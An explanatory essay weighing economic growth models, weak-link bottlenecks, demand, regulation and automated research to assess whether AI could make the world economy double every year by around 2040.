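In the models so far, the saving rate is an assumption. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive it from people's preferences. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. Machines can do every task after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after five in a more aggressive one.

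Once machines can do all work, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, a capital-output ratio of 2 years. Ten percent of capital wears out each year, and technology otherwise stays constant. People weigh consumption now against consumption later, which leads to a growth rate of

g = (1/v − δ − ρ) / η

Here ρ is people's impatience, set at 4 percent a year, and η, set at 2, measures how unwilling they are to consume little now in order to have much more later. Growth is then (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2, or 18 percent a year, which doubles output in a little under four years. Both scenarios end up at this rate, because the date of full automation affects only when the fast growth begins.

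The same assumptions imply that people save about 56 percent of output, well above the 40 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu describe as having precedents in East Asia. If people saved 20 percent with the same machines, all new capital would replace old capital and the economy would not grow. The 18 percent figure therefore depends as much on people's willingness to save as on what the machines can do.

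People might save more after full automation, because capital would earn a much higher return and more income would go to owners of capital, who tend to save more than people who live on wages. But people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving could rise or fall overall. They also find that, under standard assumptions, if technology keeps improving, saving would not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

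Combining Korinek and Suh's assumptions about saving with Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions about machines gives a doubling time of almost exactly one year if the capital-output ratio is eight months, and about 3.3 years if it is 1.8 years, the ratio that comes from an elasticity of 0.5. Yearly doubling therefore follows only from the most favourable of the assumptions that economists have published.

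### Epoch AI's model of the transition

The models above mainly describe an economy in which machines can do everything. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also simulates the years before that point. In its model, investment pays for computing power and for research into better chips and algorithms. Both increase effective computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output and so provides more money to invest.

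An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and what to invest in to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. Expanding the stock of computers or other capital quickly costs extra, and technology outside AI does not improve.

Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that the default settings give world growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. Across a range of settings, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent. At the top of that range, 60 percent a year, the economy would double in almost 18 months.

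The dates are less believable than the growth rates. Cunningham reports that the planner's best choice would have been to invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a fifth of world output and many times what companies spent. Real investors do not know how AI will develop, and no single planner decides how much the world saves. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the following decade.

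Epoch AI lists other simplifications in the model. It leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, which probably makes growth too slow. It also leaves out the need for training data and treats physical and mental work alike, although robots have so far improved more slowly than software. Both of these simplifications could make automation too fast.

### When technology improves as well

If technology raises the output of each machine, the capital-output ratio falls and growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. If technology improves at a constant rate, the growth rate rises exponentially, but output never becomes infinite.

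Growth of this kind can accelerate very slowly. Suppose the ratio starts at 3 years and output per machine rises by 1 percent a year, close to the recent pace of US total factor productivity. Even if people saved all their income, the doubling time would take about 80 years to fall to one year. If they saved 20 percent, it would take about 240 years. The economy could reach yearly doubling within a few decades only if machines were much cheaper at the start or technology improved much faster.

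Land and natural resources slow growth further, because people cannot build more of them. Korinek and Suh show that if technology stands still, even a fixed resource that accounts for 10 percent of output eventually brings growth to a halt. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, until building another is no longer worthwhile.

Steady technological progress changes that result. In a model with land, Trammell and Korinek find that the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of output. If that share is 5 percent and technology grows by 1 percent a year, output eventually grows by 20 percent a year and doubles every three and a half years. For output to double every year, technology would have to grow by about 3.5 percent a year.

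A high long-run growth rate can be irrelevant to 2040 because the economy can take so long to reach it. To grow by 20 percent a year with 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the economy needs a capital-output ratio of about ten months. In this example, the ratio can fall by no more than 1 percent a year, the rate of technological progress. Falling from 3 years to ten months would therefore take well over a century.

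Technology might also improve as a by-product of ordinary production. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it, and sometimes at related tasks. The data never wears out. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation may start quickly but later becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last.

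Farboodi and colleagues prove that if households can save and build more capital, output instead becomes infinite in finite time. More machines produce more data, which makes all the machines more productive and lets people build still more of them. The result holds even if additional data brings steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. The proof does not show when this would happen or how fast output would grow in any particular year before then.

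### Why some models reach infinity

In these models, output becomes infinite whenever doubling everything that people can build or discover more than doubles output. This is possible because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. With today's technology, twice as many factories and machine workers produce twice as much. If the larger economy also develops better technology, output more than doubles, and the next doubling takes less time. Korinek and Suh also get infinite output if machines do enough of the research, though that depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

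Erdil and Besiroglu give a general form of the argument. If doubling all inputs multiplies output, Y, by 2^d, and people reinvest a constant share of output, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(1 − 1/d). This is the hyperbolic growth of Kremer's and Roodman's models, with B equal to 1 − 1/d, so growth speeds up whenever d is above one.

With d at 1.5, for example, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. If the first takes two years, the fourth takes one year and the fifteenth takes less than a month. The whole infinite series of doublings takes less than ten years.

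As on Roodman's path, growth passes through monthly doubling on its way to daily doubling and beyond. The model must stop describing a real economy somewhere before infinity, but its equations do not show where. Davidson argues that it may still be a good guide before that point, just as other models are useful within limits. His argument is reasonable for growth of 30 percent a year, about three times as fast as China grew for decades, but much less convincing for monthly doubling, which is about 90 times as fast as China's growth.

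Epoch AI kept infinite output out of *GATE* because a planner cannot sensibly compare plans that all lead to unlimited consumption. It notes that allowing such growth would probably require adding limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines cannot easily make up for scarce resources, growth may accelerate for a substantial period and then slow down.

### How far to trust the models

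The economist Matt Clancy makes a broader objection in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu. Every growth model leaves out most of the economy, and economists choose simplifications that do little harm under normal conditions. The further growth moves outside past experience, the more likely it is that one of those simplifications will matter. The sixtyfold increase in workers per unit of equipment is an example. An elasticity of one may be close enough for small changes, but for a change that large, the elasticity assumed makes the difference between 30 percent growth and 11 percent.

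Besiroglu replied that growth has sped up by similar factors before, so a large acceleration would not be unprecedented. Even assuming AI that could do most or all human work, Clancy gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that the economy would grow at least ten times as fast as in the past century for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance. They largely agreed about what the models imply but disagreed about how much to trust them.

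Growth theory allows the economy to double every year once machines can replace workers. To double in a year, an economy that saved 40 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital annually would need capital worth about six and a half months of output. Theory cannot determine whether people could build robots, factories and power stations that cheaply, because that depends on the material, energy and time needed to make them.

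## Tasks, demand and adoption that hold growth back

In most growth models, cheap machine workers let output double quickly, provided they can do every job. If people still have to do part of the work, their output can limit the total. A factory might make millions of car bodies, but if only people could fit the brakes, it could finish cars only as fast as those people worked.

Economists call a task like fitting the brakes a weak link. Michael Kremer set out the idea in 1993. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he drew partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle.

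### How far weak links limit output

Suppose production requires many equally important tasks, and people do all of them at first. Machines then take over a share a of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts, while the displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. As long as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, is below one, output can rise at most by the factor

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

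If a and s are both 0.5, the limit is fourfold, or two doublings. One doubling comes from having twice as many workers on each remaining task. The other comes from the unlimited output of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere.

The table gives the limit for other values, with the number of doublings in brackets.

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
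|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times (1.4) | 4 times (2) | 16 times (4) |
| 90% | 27 times (4.7) | 100 times (6.6) | 10,000 times (13) |
| 99% | 720 times (9.5) | 10,000 times (13) | 100 million times (27) |

Automating the last few tasks raises the limit most. When s is 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks raises it fourfold, but going from 90 to 99 percent raises it a hundredfold. At 100 percent this limit disappears, and growth depends on what the machines cost.

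The formula limits how many times output can double, but not how quickly it does so. With 90 percent automation and s at 0.5, the economy could double every year for six years and then almost stop growing. Weak links are therefore a better argument against a long run of yearly doublings than against a short one.

The limit also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. Two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, leave everyone where they are instead, and measure a group of tasks by its share of costs, c. Unlimited automation of those tasks multiplies output by

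(1 − c)^(−s/(1 − s))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if s is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if s is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Jones and Tonetti assume that a third of GDP pays for cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. If AI could do all of this work in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with s at 0.3.

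The gain is this small partly because the office workers who lose their jobs produce nothing afterwards. If they could all do the remaining manual work as well as the people already doing it, the same model would give a gain of almost 50 percent before anyone built more equipment, which is still well short of a doubling.

Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computers as evidence for a low elasticity. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of the income of US private business fell from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but weaker evidence about machines that could do most jobs, which those computers could not.

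### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that when productivity rises in some industries, spending shifts towards the industries where it does not. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that televisions have become cheap, while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. Employers in those services have to match wages elsewhere, so an hour of care costs more even if carers do no more in that hour than before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

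Because of the cost disease, fast automation of part of the economy can produce a burst of growth that fades. Suppose s is 0.5, people start by spending half their money on goods that machines make and half on services that other people provide, and the cost of the goods relative to the services halves every year. At first, GDP grows by about 41 percent a year. After nearly seven years, the relative cost of the goods has fallen to a hundredth of its starting level, and they account for only 9 percent of spending. GDP growth has slowed to about 6.5 percent a year, although the machines are improving as fast as ever. By then, GDP has risen 3.3-fold, most of the way to the fourfold limit.

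Automation can also continue indefinitely without growth speeding up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied Baumol's idea to AI and found conditions under which growth stays steady even when machines do nearly everything. Machines take over more tasks, but the ones they already do keep getting cheaper, so capital's share of income stays well below 100 percent.

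### What past automation implies about AI

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. They had Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool, list the essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and judge how automated each one was at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

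In the same estimates, machines also got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, and machines had only got better at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

These figures are rough, and Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 87 percent falls to 57 percent. If the AI tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' 3.6-point advantage almost disappears. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

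To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, and new ideas make more automation possible. If machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, a doubling time of 28 years. They project that incomes in 2060 will be just 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth.

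Their faster scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, a rate at which output doubles about every seven and a half years. Jones (2026) showed a later version in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 and output doubles in just under six years.

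In the earlier version, output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. Extrapolating from its growth rates suggests that output would start doubling every year only in the late 2050s, two or three years before it becomes infinite. If machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

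For output to double every year in the model, with an elasticity of 0.3, machines would need to take over about 38 percent of the remaining tasks each year, as long as the stock of machines kept pace. The rate has been 1.7 percent in private business since 1950 and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. At that 38 percent rate, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19 percent to 1 percent in about six years.

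Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that something close to this will happen. Past machines each did one job, so people had to automate tasks one at a time, but a robot that could learn any job would take over many at once. The post forecasts such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Once no weak link depends on human labour, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and energy and other physical inputs become the main limits.

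That reply is right about what would follow from general-purpose robots, but when they will arrive is much less certain. The post relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks, and extends the trend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's 70-year average is also a poor guide to what would happen after such robots arrived, so most of the disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the remaining jobs. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links.

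Jones expects AI to transform the economy eventually. In an essay with the same title as the talk, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Jones has since joined Anthropic, according to Jewish World Review.

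### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet against growth of 15 percent by 2033. They hold this view even though they agree that AI capabilities are advancing extremely fast and that standard growth theory allows the economy to double every year.

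In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on what machines produce
- buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value
- explosive growth in technology because AI automates research

If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 3 percent. But they are not independent, because AI good enough to do every job would probably also be good at research and at securing computer systems. The chance of such growth also depends on whether it needs all five.

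### How quickly firms could automate

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, notes that the switch to electricity began in the 1890s and finished in the 1940s, with electricity overtaking steam power around 1920. Farmers in the Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another 20 years to become common in the Corn Belt. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards.

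Delays like these can keep annual growth moderate even when the total gain is very large. When s is 0.5, 90 percent automation can raise output at most a hundredfold. That rise amounts to growth of 9.6 percent a year if it takes 50 years and 26 percent a year if it takes 20. For output to double every year, it would have to take less than seven years.

AI companies have more reason than most firms to adopt AI quickly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, but human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many employees now spend time building tools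 to keep track of the agents, though AI might take over that work too.

At a Harvard event in September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that the range of tasks models can do on their own doubles every four to seven months. But large firms often keep the information models need in separate systems that the models cannot reach, and reorganising it is expensive. Zhao (2026), who reported the event for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes McCrory's "J-curve", in which companies pay the costs of reorganising before they see the benefits.

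Regulation also causes delays. Data centres need permits, and licensing rules can require a person to do work that a machine could do. Under the weak-link formula with s at 0.3, a law that reserved 10 percent of tasks for people would still allow output to rise 27-fold if displaced workers could move into those tasks. But extra workers would not shorten the wait for a permit or a safety trial.

The best reply is that firms would not have to redesign themselves around AI that can do a whole job. They could take it on like a new employee, or new companies staffed mostly by machines could displace them. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and adding a million workers to the economy. Anthropic's experience suggests one reason to reject it, which is that somebody has to decide what AI agents should do and check the results. AI that could reliably manage other AI would remove much of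 that problem.

Competition between countries could also weaken regulation. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first is ten times as large after a decade. Few governments would accept falling that far behind a rival. But this pressure would build only after the fast-growing country had pulled ahead, so it seems more likely to shorten regulatory delays than to eliminate them.

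### What people would keep buying

Even after machines can make most things, people might spend their money on other things. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. The Foundation for American Innovation gives coffee as an example. Machines can already pour it, but Starbucks baristas in Washington, DC, earned an average of $17.47 an hour plus tips in 2023 because people with high incomes will pay for a human to serve them.

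Land is a harder constraint because AI cannot create more of it, as Conversable Economist points out. If richer people compete for the same seaside houses, they push up the price without adding to the number of houses. Taller buildings and faster transport can help people get more use out of the same land. In the growth models with land, steady technological progress offsets the shortage, but this can take a very long time.

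Full automation would answer part of this objection, since machines that can do every job can do the messy ones too. People would still prefer human service, but that limits what consumers want more than what the economy can build, because mines, chip factories and power stations can run without it. The output of machines could therefore double every year even while people spent most of their own money on concerts, restaurants and land.

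In that case, GDP would grow more slowly than the output of machines. If half of all spending went on investment goods whose output doubled every year, and consumption grew by 5 percent, GDP would double in a little under two years. The more of their income people spent on services that only people can provide, the longer GDP would take to double.

### Who would buy the output

Some people worry that automation would destroy the demand for its own products. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's version of this argument. Ford argues that the people who buy what businesses sell depend on jobs for their income, so an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines take most of the jobs.

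Lower wages do not reduce total income by themselves. If a company replaces its workers with machines and sells as much as before, the money it used to pay in wages goes to its owners and suppliers. Demand falls only if they neither spend nor invest that money. The Foundation for American Innovation also considers the opposite case, in which owners put everything into more capital. Production would then far exceed consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the economy with the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". But the foundation regards shortages of demand as temporary, because governments and central banks can correct them.

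Investment can also replace consumer demand for a long time. A robot factory can sell robots to mines, the mines can sell metal to power companies, and the power companies can sell electricity to the robot factory. All the new machines count towards GDP. In Korinek and Suh's model, households choose to save more than half of output after full automation because the return on investment is so high.

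Governments could also be buyers, particularly if they fear each other. US real GDP grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, while the government bought weapons on a huge scale and rationed many consumer goods. The country had idle workers and factories at the start, so it could not have kept up that pace for long. Still, the episode shows that consumers do not have to drive rapid growth.

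Private investors are less reliable, because they could stop building machines if they lose confidence that someone will eventually want what the machines produce. Weak demand therefore seems more likely to interrupt very fast growth than to make it impossible.

### Cyberattacks

Weak links could make the damage from AI arrive sooner than its benefits. Jones argues that machines have to strengthen nearly every link before output rises much, but an attacker needs to break only one. He suggests, for example, that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

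However, a single attack would have to be extremely destructive to affect long-run growth. An economy that doubles every year makes up a 10 percent loss of output in less than two months if its growth rate stays the same. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

Repeated attacks would do more harm. If attacks destroyed an extra 10 percent of the capital stock every year, the growth rate of capital would fall by 10 percentage points, which would cancel most of the growth that Moll and Imas expect. Companies might also respond by disconnecting important systems or requiring people to approve what machines do, which would bring back the weak links that automation had removed.

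### Automated research

Moll and Imas's remaining assumption is that AI will make technology improve explosively. Research also has weak links. Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of research. The productivity of human research has also been falling.

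But double-digit growth is possible without explosive technological progress. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation leads to growth of 18 percent a year even though technology does not improve afterwards. Moll and Imas therefore go too far in saying that all five assumptions must hold, although Korinek and Suh's result depends on very high saving and fairly cheap machines.

Doubling every year is much harder, because the capital-output ratio would have to fall from years to months. That would almost certainly take large improvements in technology, and faster research is the most likely way to get them by 2040.

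### What GDP misses

When prices collapse, measured growth depends heavily on how statisticians add up different goods and services. In the earlier example, machine-made goods became a hundred times cheaper relative to services in just under seven years, and people bought 18 times as many goods and 1.8 times as many services. Total output rose tenfold at the original prices but only doubled at the new ones, because the goods that had multiplied were now worth very little. Measures of real GDP that update prices every year, as the US measure does, would rise about 3.3-fold.

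All three figures describe the same economy. Output of cars, computers and other machine-made goods would double more than four times, while GDP would double less than twice. An economist measuring GDP and an engineer counting goods could therefore agree on what had happened but disagree about whether output was doubling every year.

New products can also lower measured GDP growth. GDP statistics count the growth of a product once people can buy it, but they largely miss the gain from its introduction. If people switch most of their spending from older goods whose output is growing very quickly to a new kind of good whose output is growing slowly, measured growth can fall even though everyone is better off. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that economic theory alone therefore cannot settle whether full automation would raise GDP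 growth.

Some of AI's largest benefits might hardly appear in GDP. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based medical research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. GDP would include the cost of the treatments and anything people produced during the extra years, but not the value to them of living longer.

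## Whether automated research can keep raising productivity

Even with machines that could do every job, the economy could double every year only if its capital were worth no more than about six and a half months of output, assuming that 40 percent of output is saved and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. If capital starts at three years of output, each machine would have to become about 5.6 times as productive. That would take about 190 years at the recent growth rate of US total factor productivity, 0.9 percent a year, so research would have to speed up enormously for the economy to double yearly by 2040.

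### The research equation

Many economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of productivity = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is current productivity, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually at most one, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as productivity rises. If β is one, doubling productivity halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

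Growth accelerates when S^λ rises faster than A^β. Since a power grows at its exponent times the growth rate of its base, the condition is

λ × growth rate of S > β × growth rate of A

If the two sides are equal, productivity grows at a steady rate. If the number of researchers never changes, the left side is zero and growth keeps slowing. If β is 3, each doubling of productivity then takes eight times as long as the one before.

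### Ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. They measured US research effort by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then compared this number with growth in total factor productivity, decade by decade.

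In the United States, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by almost half. Growth per researcher therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products and firms, because the national figures could be misleading if an economy might avoid this problem by moving to new fields as ideas in old ones run out. They found the same decline in almost all of them. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

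The table gives their estimates of β, with λ set at one. Each time the thing being improved doubles, research effort has to grow by the factor in the last column to keep the growth rate the same. The ranges for crops come from two measures of research spending.

| What research improves | β | Effort needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of individual firms | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
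| US total factor productivity | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 79 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 150 times |

Chips have a low β because their density has doubled so many times. Growth per researcher fell slightly faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chip density grew by 35 percent a year while national productivity grew by less than 2 percent. Doubling the productivity of an entire economy is a much larger achievement than doubling the density of a chip.

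Bloom and colleagues lowered β for the whole economy to 3.1 in the version they published in 2020. Even that may be too high. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that good ideas have become harder to sell, which would lower productivity growth even if researchers were as inventive as ever. That would be only partly good news for automated research, since more inventions would not raise productivity much if firms had trouble selling them.

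### How much research yearly doubling would need

If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort has to grow eightfold each time productivity doubles to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Doubling productivity every year through research alone would therefore require effort to grow eightfold a year, and doubling it every month would require effort to grow eightfold a month, or almost 70 billion-fold a year.

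Research effort would also have to jump at the start. Going from 0.9 percent growth to yearly doubling raises the growth rate about 77-fold, so it would take 77 times as many researchers if λ is one. After five yearly doublings, the economy would need 2.5 million times today's research effort.

The jump would be larger if researchers duplicated much of each other's work. Long-run growth data determine the ratio of β to λ much better than either number separately. If λ is 0.5, the same data imply a β of about 1.5. Effort still has to grow eightfold per doubling, but the initial jump becomes 77 squared, or about 5,900-fold.

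But output can double every year even if productivity doesn't. Once machines do all the work and are cheap enough, the economy can keep doubling by building more of them. Research then has to deliver the 5.6-fold improvement only once. Over 15 years, that requires productivity to grow about 12 percent a year. Research effort would start at 13 times today's level and end at about 2,200 times, far less than if research alone had to double output every year.

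Monthly doubling at the same saving rate would require a 63-fold increase in productivity. Achieving that increase over 15 years would take about 31 times today's research effort at the start and almost 8 million times at the end.

### How AI could supply the researchers

AI researchers, unlike human ones, might increase in number eightfold a year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many OpenAI could run with its present computing power. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of tests AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that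 leading AI companies employ.

The estimate assumes that AI as good as top human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. Current models still need a lot of help. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can do in hours or days.

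The number of AI researchers would grow as companies installed more chips and as each chip did more work. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that better software lets the same chips do about 2.5 times as much of a given task each year. Together, these trends multiply AI labour roughly sixfold a year.

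That is close to eightfold. If AI did all research and β were 3, productivity would eventually double about every 14 months. With software improvements alone, it would double every two and a quarter years. But the chip trend cannot last long unless the economy grows fast enough to pay for it. The calculation also leaves out everything research needs besides more researchers.

### Whether AI research can feed itself

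AI researchers could also work on making AI more efficient, which would provide more AI researchers. Suppose they do all the work on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run, so research effort grows at the same rate as software efficiency. The two growth rates in the acceleration condition cancel, leaving λ > β. Chan and colleagues write this as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

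For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3. For AI research, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields, which suggest that AI progress would speed up. The evidence is weak, since only one of the three 90 percent intervals lies entirely above one. Computing power also grew quickly over the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

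Chan and colleagues use the average estimates, λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, to calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is one and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

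Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that these estimates combine. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the same tasks, but research is still held back by the tasks only people can do. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread across more tasks, leaving less for each.

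Capability and efficiency therefore both have to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each. The return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of one. This estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies almost as fast. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of simulations, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ tenfold.

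The calculation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that software progress on a fixed stock of chips could not keep accelerating if testing an idea takes more computing power as AI models get larger. They don't know whether tests must grow with the models, since small experiments already predict some results at much greater scale.

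AI may also run out of easy improvements. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks every apple within reach but leaves the higher ones. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of a professional's work. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) considers several ways an acceleration could stall and finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. A long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities remains possible.

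### Steps that have to happen in order

Research effort can grow much faster than it can be put to use. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With enough researchers, any growth rate is possible immediately under the research equation, which leaves out this limit.

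Trammell's solution is to add the tools that let researchers work in parallel, such as an accurate simulator of the production line or software that coordinates thousands of AI agents. If those tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or growth settles at a higher but steady rate. Nobody has good measurements of how fast these tools improve.

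The longest step in AI research is usually training a new model, which takes about three months. Developers can shorten this wait by training more efficiently, and avoid some of it by improving an existing model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that capability cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time needed for one round of improvement, shrinks towards zero. Progress can still accelerate with a fixed generation time, but only if each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

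The table shows how much productivity would have to improve per round if each round had to wait for the results of the previous one.

| Length of one round | Productivity doubling yearly | Productivity doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 8 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 17 million times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 10^18 times |

The table overstates the problem for fields with largely independent projects, because researchers can start a second project before the first has finished. A ten-year trial delays one treatment by ten years, but companies can run a thousand trials at once. The wait matters much more when each design depends on what went wrong with the last one.

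### From software to the rest of the economy

Mathematics shows what AI can do when research needs no physical experiments. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted it. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

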